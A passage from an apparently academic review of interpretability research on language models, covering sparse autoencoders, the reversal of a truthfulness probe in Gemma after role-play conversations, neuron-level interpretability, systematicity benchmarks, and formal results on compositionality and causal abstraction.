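The formats in these experiments are separate prompts, but context also changes from one word to the next. Researchers often study this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the standard training objective is a poor match for language. With xₜ as the activation vector at position t, zₜ as the strengths of the features there, and D as the matrix of feature vectors, training minimises

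Σₜ (|xₜ − Dzₜ|² + λR(zₜ)),

where R is a penalty for using many features and λ sets its weight. Each term in the sum involves only one position. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at the others, and that the number of features needed doesn't grow along the text.

Neither assumption holds for language models. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text than near its start. Combinations of the vectors for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the next token's vector. They also prove that an autoencoder limited to fewer features than the activations require must sometimes assign different features to nearly identical activations.

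Their example is "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by the similarity of their standard autoencoder features suggested the misleading reading, in which "the old man" is a phrase. Their own method divides each activation vector into a part predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new. Grouping the words by the predictable part gave the correct reading. The two methods reconstruct the activations about equally well, so information about the sentence's structure was present, but the standard features obscured it.

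A feature can violate independence along a text without changing its meaning. For example, a feature for Harry Potter could stay active for a whole chapter and stand for Harry Potter throughout. To test whether a part's meaning shifts, researchers have to keep the question fixed and change the text before it.

### Fitting a direction for "factual"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had a language model write general yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This kept a probe from succeeding just by favoring "yes" or "no".

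The researchers supplied each question with both possible answers and recorded the activation vector while Gemma processed the "Yes" or "No". They could therefore see how the model represents an answer that it would not have given. They fitted a probe to 90 per cent of the questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe gives each answer a score φ, and its success on a set of questions is the margin

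Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)].

If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 2, it subtracts 3.

In one prompt, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the model went along and gave false answers to two questions. After this exchange, the probe scored false answers to other questions higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The probe may have picked up which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

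The training data for the main experiments included opposite-day versions of the general questions. On opposite day, Gemma gets 12 per cent of general questions right, compared with 99 per cent normally. A direction that still marks the true answers on opposite day therefore can't simply be tracking what the model will say.

### Conversations that reverse it

The researchers then used two conversations. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither, but the researchers presented both to it as its own.

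General facts remained clearly separated along the direction after both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin became negative, meaning the probe scored the false answers higher than the true ones. Gemma's answers also changed, and the table shows how many it got right.

| questions | no conversation | after consciousness | after chakras |
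|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| the model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The researchers counted denials of consciousness as factual, which is open to dispute. They added the chakras conversation because its answers are less ambiguous.

They also chose the probe's layer partly by how well it still separated general facts after these conversations, so the stability of those facts partly reflects that choice. The contrast with the topic questions is more informative. It appeared in every layer from the point where factuality first became readable, about a third of the way through the network.

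Gemma's representations changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal doesn't depend on the script. In another script, two models argue about whether they are conscious, and the direction reversed back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticises its own replies. This moved the topic questions back towards the true answers, but the margin did not become positive.

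Stories had a much weaker effect. After Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representations of related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious caused a somewhat larger shift, but one much smaller than the conversations caused. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, though the smallest model may make poorer use of long contexts.

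The researchers also found the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company. They couldn't test the longer conversations on it, because without any conversation it answered only 52 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly. An unsupervised method for finding the direction in Gemma gave similar reversals but was less reliable, even on general facts.

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tried to steer Gemma by moving its activations along a direction that predicts whether "yes" is the correct answer. They fitted this direction to vectors just before the answer, because the main probe reads a vector after the answer is already in place. With no conversation, the change made Gemma more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same change made it more likely to answer no to questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse after the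 consciousness conversation.

These results come from a handful of conversations and a few concepts, since each conversation needs its own questions. Lampinen and colleagues cite a related change in a 2025 study by Park and colleagues, in which models read sequences produced by a random walk over a grid, so each item was next to the previous one on the grid. As the models read more, their representations reorganised to reflect the grid. Conversations can cause faster changes, and with more natural text. The grid study also differs because the models learn new relations between the items, which needn't contradict what they previously represented about those items.

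### What the reversed direction stood for

One possible explanation of the reversal is that the direction always represented what the current speaker would sincerely maintain, rather than truth. The opposite-day control rules out that the direction represents the answer the model is about to give, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because someone playing opposite day gives false answers without believing them. The speaker in the chakras conversation does seem to believe in chakras, and presumably still believes that sound can't cross a vacuum. If this explanation is right, the direction was stable and the researchers mislabeled it.

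Another explanation is that the direction stayed the same but what it represents changed. Within a single context, it would have to represent truth when the subject is sound and falsehood when the subject is chakras. It can't simply have switched from "true" to "false", because it still marked the true answers to general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues lean towards role play as the explanation. On this view, the direction still represents truth, but the model takes on a role and sorts some statements differently. An actor who says "It is true that I killed the king" uses "true" in its usual sense, though he is pretending. Role play fits the argument between the two models, where the direction reversed so quickly that the model's general knowledge is unlikely to have changed. It also fits the weak effect of stories, which do not put the model in the role of a believer.

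An intervention could show whether the content changed. Researchers could give Gemma a claim it has no reason to accept or reject, such as that a certain small town has two bridges, and move the representation of that claim towards "factual". They would then ask a question whose answer depends on the claim. If Gemma relies on the claim more, both with no conversation and after the one about chakras, the direction has kept its effect. If it relies on the claim less after the conversation, the content has probably changed. They would also have to try this with claims about chakras, in case the content depends on the topic. If the intervention had no effect in any context, a probe could read the direction but the model would not be using it.

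The reversed steering does not establish that the content changed, because it involves a different direction at a different position and appeared after only one of the two conversations. Since later layers are nonlinear, the effect of adding a fixed vector depends on the activations it is added to, and can reverse even if the direction has kept its meaning.

Researchers could distinguish a mislabelled direction from role play that reclassifies statements by looking for another direction that still separates true from false claims about chakras after the conversation. They would fit it to many role-playing conversations and test it on new ones, to rule out a direction that only fits the topics in the original conversations. If they found one, the model would have kept a record of the truth while playing the role, and the original direction probably tracked the role's point of view. Anthropic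 found that when Claude plays a character, patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active at the start of each turn. This suggests that a model can keep track of a pretence while taking part in it, but nobody has shown that Gemma does so in these conversations. Failing to find a second direction would weakly favour reclassification, since the model could store the record in a form that no linear probe can read.

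A language of thought can accommodate a mislabelled direction, because the mistake is the researcher's. It can also accommodate reclassification, because a thinker who changes their mind, or pretends to, can apply the same concept of truth to different statements. A change in what the direction represents is a more serious problem. If one rule reversed the direction for every subject at once, later processes could correct for it, as they could for the effect of a cup on the representation of coffee. But if the direction stood for truth on some subjects and falsehood on others, with no rule determining which, an argument with one premise about sound and one about chakras would fail for the same reason that the argument about turtles and Ferraris fails when "slower than" changes meaning halfway through.

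Gemma's answers give some reason to doubt that the direction came to stand for falsehood when the subject was chakras. After the chakras conversation, the model got 95 per cent of the general questions right and none of the questions about chakras, so on both subjects it generally gave the answers that scored higher along the direction. If the direction had come to stand for falsehood on chakras, the model should have rejected the high-scoring answers about them, unless the way it uses the direction had also reversed. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the direction representing the same thing on both subjects, whether that was truth or what the current speaker would maintain.

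## Whether the parts that interpretability tools find belong to the network

Lampinen and colleagues chose the concept "factual" before they fitted a direction for it. To find parts that nobody has specified in advance, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders or similar networks, like the one used to find Claude's features for smallness and opposites. The features these networks find could be parts that the model uses in its computation, or just one of many convenient ways to describe its activity.

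### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which reads an activation vector x from one layer of the model, and a decoder, which writes an approximation x̂ of the same vector. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the two steps, which in simpler notation are

z = σ(xE + b) and x̂ = zD + c.

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and the function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero. As before, z holds the features' strengths and D holds their vectors, and the autoencoder is trained to produce a close match with few active features. Researchers don't specify what the features should stand for, but name them after training, usually by giving a language model the texts in which a feature was most active.

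The list of features can be longer than the activation vector because the model uses only a few features at a time. For example, three features could share two units if their vectors were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.73) has dot products of −1, 2 and −1 with them. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves only the second feature, and multiplying its vector by 2 recovers the activation. This method gives the wrong strengths when the first two features occur together. If both have strength 1, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and the same steps find each at only half strength. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlap between features matters only to the extent that they are active at the same time.

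Features look like good candidates for constituents. Each feature has the same vector wherever it occurs, and removing one leaves the others unchanged. Adding features together doesn't bind them, but they could be the reusable parts that a network binds.

However, looking like a constituent is weak evidence that a feature is one. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from features that don't.

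### Different lists from the same model

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. With 131,000 features for one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs.

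Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether training on more data makes the lists of features agree. They paired the features of each autoencoder one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design applied to Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched their partners rose from 2 per cent after 5 million tokens of training to 29 per cent after 50 million. So some of the disagreement comes from too little training. But the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, judging by how well the model predicted text from the reconstructions. Two autoencoders can evidently reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing almost no features.

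Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the lists converge as the amount of data grows. One condition is that there is a single best list, ignoring the order of entries. If several lists are equally good, no amount of data is enough to choose between them.

Some evidence suggests that the lists have more in common than their individual entries indicate. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that features span similar spaces even in different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same town, one measuring distances to the north and east and the other to the northeast and northwest, and agree on where everything is despite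 having no axis in common.

If this comparison is right, the unstable features are arbitrary axes, and the subspace is a better candidate for a constituent. Guarini answered the same problem with tensor products by arguing that a network's wiring can favour one way of dividing a representation into parts. With a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's own wiring favours the division, so researchers still have to show that the model's later layers use the same axes.

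### Features that go silent

Lengthening the list of features often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature stops responding in particular cases because a narrower feature covers them. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024, using the example of a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not respond to "short". A feature specific to that word carried the information instead.

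The training objective rewards absorption. Suppose the model represents "short" as s + t, where s means beginning with S, t means everything else about the word, and the two are orthogonal vectors of length 1. A faithful list would use both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another list keeps s for other words but replaces t with (s + t)/√2, which reconstructs "short" by itself at a strength of 1.41. Both lists reconstruct the word exactly, but a penalty on either the number of active features or their total strength favours the second. More training therefore shouldn't help, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more data didn't systematically reduce absorption. Autoencoders trained on less data often did better than the reference.

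In this example the model represents the first letter exactly the same way in every word. A researcher who saw the feature fail to activate on "short" might mistake this fault in the tool for a lack of cross-context stability in the model. Fitting a probe for the first letter would be a useful check, because the probe would still detect the s in "short".

Splitting raises the question of which features are atomic. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues, who found no set of atomic features that stays the same when the length of the list changes. When they trained another autoencoder on the features, it broke one for Einstein down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The Einstein feature could still be a complex constituent, but a method can't identify the atomic features if its smallest units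 depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

### Concepts with a shape

Some concepts are poorly described by a list of separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time in simple texts and recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for days of the week formed a ring, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Curved regions like these, with few dimensions, are called manifolds in this literature. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of one value's region to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

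A ring can also have useful structure that a list of separate features leaves out. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, going to the next day is always a rotation of about 51 degrees. One matrix can do this for every day, much as one matrix swapped the roles of John and Mary. Adding the same vector to every day couldn't do this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The steering experiment doesn't show that Llama computes the next day by rotation, but a reader given only a list of seven unrelated features would miss the possibility.

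Bhalla and colleagues describe two good ways for an autoencoder to represent a manifold. The compact solution uses a small, fixed group of features that together span the whole manifold, and the other tiles the manifold with features that each respond to one stretch of it. In artificial data with known manifolds in 128 dimensions, a 512-feature autoencoder came closest to the compact solution when it used about four features at a time. With fewer, it split each manifold among unrelated groups of features, and with many more, it used redundant features that were no longer specific to anything. Autoencoders trained on real activations mostly learned a fragmented mixture of the two solutions.

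This could explain several of the earlier failures. A ring can be cut into segments in many equally good ways, so different seeds would produce different features. Strengthening a single feature would push the activation off the ring, into a region the model doesn't normally use. Neither failure would imply that the model has no stable representation of the days.

A part of this kind is more like a position on a map than like a word. A language of thought could still use it by treating the whole ring as a variable and a position on the ring as its value, though some of the language's vocabulary would then not be separate symbols.

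### What a feature does when it is active

Even a stable feature may have a misleading name, because labels usually describe when a feature is active rather than how it affects the model's output. The encoder determines when the feature is active and the decoder determines its effect, and these can differ.

Liu and Deng tested the decoder side by calculating which words each feature would make the model more likely to write. A feature passed if its top ten words resembled each other in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on a few words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. The exact shares mean little because Liu and Deng chose the thresholds, but the features that passed did affect the model as predicted. In at least 88 per cent of pairs at every layer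 tested, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparable feature that failed. A feature that fails may still have a function, such as helping to determine which words attention selects.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model stressed that it was only an AI. Without intervention, 87.5 per cent of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers if the label described its effect, but at one setting the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that setting the disclaimers had disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent, but a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer result, in which a collective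 "we" replaced the disclaimers.

These were large changes. At the setting that produced the philosopher, the added vector was about a third as long as the average activation vector, so the model may have been outside its usual range. The label could still be right for the strengths that occur in ordinary text. But the experiment does undermine testing a label at only one strength.

Another of their experiments shows that a feature can matter even if removing it seems to do nothing. Suppressing any one of three features, with labels such as "philosophy of mind" and "wonder", left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three made the model write recipes with placeholders instead of ingredients. A strict check found such text in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. The features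 can apparently compensate for one another, so changing one part at a time may miss the ones a model depends on.

### The case for neurons

Here, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of the network's own layers, usually a feedforward layer in transformers. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts, as when three features share two units.

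Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the standard view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had helped establish that view with a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it.

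According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay makes clear that a neuron that detects V shapes still detects cats and cars. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, which is to explain what makes a state represent one property and not "cat or car". The V shape is the better answer here because it also predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives pool tables as an example, and adds that the neuron does not respond to the face of a dobermann.

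Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. Cammarata's new look at 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, which found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning, offers a fairer comparison, although the tools and the standard have changed since 2023.

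One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring meanings recursive generalization and considers it orderly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as a single meaning and on how many weak activations are included.

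The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements. At each step, the researchers switched off the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in a Qwen model's expert layers, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had a language model predict from a neuron's description whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

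Larger models may not be simpler in every respect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the increase in its error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) focuses on what neurons add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth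 Gospel, but John does not appear in the standard description of when the neuron is active.

A neuron's output weights are fixed after training, so each time it is active it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative. Its vehicle is therefore stable, but its content need not be what a language of thought requires. The neuron in Llama seems to stand for a name rather than a person, since it is active for both a computer program and an evangelist named John. A thought about a particular John would need something else to specify which one.

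### What single-purpose neurons would leave distributed

If these researchers are right, neurons have a better claim to belong to the network than an autoencoder's features do. The nonlinear function in a feedforward layer acts on each neuron separately, so the network's structure favours dividing the layer's activity into neurons over dividing it in other ways. Researchers can also identify neurons without training a second network from a random seed. Neurons may be just as economical too, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

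The idea of distributed representation would still hold, because it never required units to be meaningless. Smolensky represented coffee as a pattern over units that each stood for something, such as a burnt odour. Similarly, a neuron for V shapes is part of the patterns for cats, cars and pool tables. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of them represent something related to the fact. Researchers would have to abandon the claim that networks routinely use one unit for unrelated concepts. That claim is the main reason for thinking that a network's parts are visible only after another network has separated them.

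Readable neurons would not amount to a language of thought. Some of Cammarata's examples have complex meanings, such as the neuron for feeling vindicated when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A&B", this neuron has a description with parts but has no parts itself. The network could still build the meaning from parts if the neuron takes input from others that stand for bargains and for vindication, and if those neurons also feed other combinations. Settling this requires looking at the connections between neurons. A catalogue of feedforward neurons would also leave out the attention heads that match tags and fetch words.

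Nanda worries about completeness, which Hindustan Times illustrates with an example. A neuron that detects pointed objects could represent something quite different when it fires together with one for socks. Describing each neuron separately would miss this. In the terms used for the coffee cups, this would be an interaction, and a list of neurons can't show how many interactions there are.

Neurons also split into more specific ones as networks get larger. When Cammarata trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This dependence on network size is less arbitrary than dependence on the length of a list, because the neurons really are part of each network, but it makes it harder to say when two networks share a concept.

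### The same concept in another network

Philosophers argued about this question long before sparse autoencoders. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that its meaning depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. Fodor and Lepore objected in the 1990s that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If two dimensions count as the same because they represent the same property, Churchland's account of sameness of meaning assumes what it was meant to explain. If no two networks have the same dimensions, his account implies that no two networks share a concept.

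Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell argued in 2000 that two networks' representations can be compared without matching their dimensions. They gave both networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of resulting activation patterns within each network, and correlated the two sets of distances. Suppose one network represents red as (0, 0), orange as (1, 0) and blue as (1, 3), and another represents them as (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (2, 4, 1). The networks have different numbers of units, but in both, red is 1 from orange and about 3.16 from blue, and orange is 3 from blue. In their experiments, networks that learned the same classification task developed similar distances even with different numbers of hidden units and different input codes.

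This answers the objection that nobody could compare the two spaces, but it is less successful as an account of meaning. If a third network swapped the positions of red and orange, its three distances would still correlate at 0.99 with those of the first. More colours would make such a swap easier to detect, but a high overall correlation does not guarantee that any particular concept is in the right place. Researchers also know which point is red only because they showed each network something red. Causal contact with the world therefore helps determine what a point means, a role Churchland gave to position, and this brings the account closer to Fodor's own view of meaning.

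The studies of random seeds support Laakso and Cottrell's narrower point that matching axes is not a reasonable test of whether two models share a concept. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can differ in most of their axes. The spaces that the features span are more similar than the axes, both between runs and between models.

Similar geometry may also come with similar effects. *Signal in the Noise* searched two small models for concepts that seem unrelated but interfere with each other. Interventions based on the patterns the two models shared predictably affected larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, without access to their internals. Random packing in each model would not produce this agreement. The concepts may be related in ways people have overlooked, as cats and cars were in Cammarata's neuron, or the models may have learned the same accidental associations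 from similar training text.

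## What evidence would show that a network's representations are compositional

Most claims that neural networks are compositional are based on the networks' outputs rather than their activations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes behavioural systematicity, which is getting new combinations right, from representational systematicity, which is having inner states built from the same reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought has representational systematicity. Benchmarks usually measure only behaviour, even when their designers present them as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

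Psychologists know this problem from work with animals. In one task, an animal sees a pair of red shapes and has to choose a pair of blue shapes over a pair with one red and one blue. Vegner and colleagues cite experiments in which some animals solved the task by responding to how varied each set was, without reasoning about relations, even though the task seems to require the concept of sameness.

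### Three grades of new sentence

In 1994, Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity by how new the test sentences are:

- Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which every word has already occurred in the same position. A learner that knows "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only this to handle "Mary loves John".
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses, provided that each word in the clause has occurred in the same position in a simple sentence.
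- Strong systematicity covers words in positions they have never occupied in training, in simple sentences or in embedded clauses.

By this standard, Chalmers's network for passive sentences showed weak systematicity, because almost every word had already filled every position it could take.

Vegner and colleagues apply the levels to SCAN, a test that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. It has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which a network must turn into sequences of actions. Splitting the commands randomly between training and testing probably tests only weak systematicity. Even when researchers withhold 98 per cent of the commands from training, each test command without "and" appears in the training set about eight times on average, as part of longer commands. A split that tests longer action sequences than any in training requires at least quasi-systematicity.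 Another split, meant to test strong systematicity, shows the network one word only on its own during training, then tests it on commands that combine that word with others. Yet Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks, without structured representations, are enough to score well on SCAN.

Lake and Baroni trained their 2023 network, whose limits Goodale and Mascarenhas exposed, on many small invented languages. This method is called metalearning, or learning to learn. Russin and colleagues suggest that training a large language model on ordinary text can work as a kind of metalearning, so training on invented languages may not be necessary. But metalearning could give a network either reusable parts or a better set of shortcuts, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

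Low scores can be misleading too. In COGS, another benchmark, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing what the formulas meant, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

What a score shows about a network's representations depends on the test. If the network could pass by a shortcut, neither success nor failure is informative. If the test requires recombination and the network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Only examining its activations could confirm this, and a network that passed without such representations would refute their inference. If the network fails such a test, it may lack the representations, or it may have them and not use them. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that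 had them but didn't use them, which Kobayashi and colleagues trained on tasks that combined hidden variables. Kobayashi and colleagues could decode the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new combinations until they added another network that took the decoded variables as input.

### Any assignment of meanings can be made compositional

To judge whether a network's representations are compositional, we need a standard for what counts as compositional, and the usual definition is too weak. It requires only that the meaning of a whole be a function of the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, and even a table of unrelated entries is a function. In *Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier describes a function that satisfies this definition but gives "my house is large" its normal meaning while making "my house is yellow" mean that my turtle is yellow, because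 it treats "yellow" as a cue to talk about the speaker's favourite pet.

Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved in 1994 that this problem is general. Let m(s) be whatever an expression s originally means. The proof gives every expression a new meaning μ(s), which is itself a function, so that

μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The new meaning of a whole is thus the new meaning of one part applied to the new meaning of the other, and μ(s) applied to the expression s itself returns the original meaning of s. This works because μ(s) has a separate entry for every expression that can follow s. For example, the new meaning of "high" has one entry for "wall" and another for "seas", so "high seas" becomes as compositional as "high wall".

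Numerals are an example of how much the construction can hide. If a numeral grows by adding digits on the right, its value is ten times the old value plus the new digit, so "47" is 10 × 4 + 7. If it grows by adding digits on the left, Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the new digit and the old value gives the right value. If numerals can begin with zero, no function of those two values works, because "7" and "07" both stand for seven, but putting a 4 in front produces 47 in one case and 407 in the other. Zadrozny's theorem still provides a compositional semantics for these numerals by giving "7" and "07" different new meanings.

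Pelletier reports that Dag Westerståhl objected to this step because the construction gives each expression its own meaning without any motivation, and that Kazmi and Pelletier objected that it yields only pointers to meanings. *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* replies that the standard definition doesn't require synonyms to stay synonymous. The reply is correct, but it also shows that the definition rules nothing out without an extra condition.

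Requiring the function to be computable would not help, since a computer can look up entries in a table. Zadrozny instead allows only functions from a restricted class. If the combining function must be a polynomial of degree 1, the numerals that grow to the right have a compositional semantics, but those that grow to the left don't. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny proposes choosing the simplest compositional semantics. For Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates, that would mean choosing twenty entries and a rule instead of a list of 100 sentences.

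### Any network can be matched to any algorithm

A similar problem affects the map between a network's activations and the parts that researchers look for. Many researchers use causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a network with a simple algorithm by making corresponding changes to both. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". An algorithm for this task could have a variable that records whether the giver was named first or second. Researchers replace the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds this variable with the same part of its activations on another text, then check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

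The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first rewrite the activation vector in new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates and then reverse the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function is allowed, a map that makes the match perfect always exists under five conditions:

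1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Because each input produces a distinct activation, the map can work roughly like a lookup table, assigning to every possible swap an activation that produces the algorithm's answer.

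In practice, Sutter and colleagues didn't need the last condition. With a flexible map, language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. The maps worked on new texts, but not on names absent from their training data. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and their success followed the model's own performance more closely. This suggests that linear maps are more informative, though the researchers say they can't justify that intuition formally.

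*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that this theorem resembles the older triviality results about meaning. The paper accepts that even a contrived map shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, a model that really has an algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two numbers should still get the answer right when the price is in Turkish lira. The paper argues that such predictions are more likely to be correct when the algorithm's variables correspond to vehicles native to the network.

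A test for compositional representations therefore needs a simple, fixed map. If the map has enough parameters to store an answer for each case, a perfect match shows only the map's capacity. If researchers fit a new map for each context, they hide the variation they are trying to measure. The rule that combines the parts must also be simple and fixed. Linear maps are the usual choice, but some nonlinear maps must be allowed too, because the representations of some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on curves.

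### When a successful swap is an illusion

A simple map can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing activity along a direction can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, when the effect comes from a normally dormant pathway. The direction combines two components. One distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but doesn't normally distinguish the inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also include a component that later layers ignore, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the result is an illusion.

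Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a more general version of the problem. Suppose one number in a network records the gender of the subject, with −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. Another number controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their vectors are

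man = (−3, −1) and woman = (3, −1).

Now suppose we give the man's vector the woman's value along the direction halfway between the two axes. This adds (3, 3), and the result is (0, 2). The network then writes a plural verb, as if it had a rule that men take "is" and women take "are", but the connection between the two coordinates comes from the swap, not from the network.

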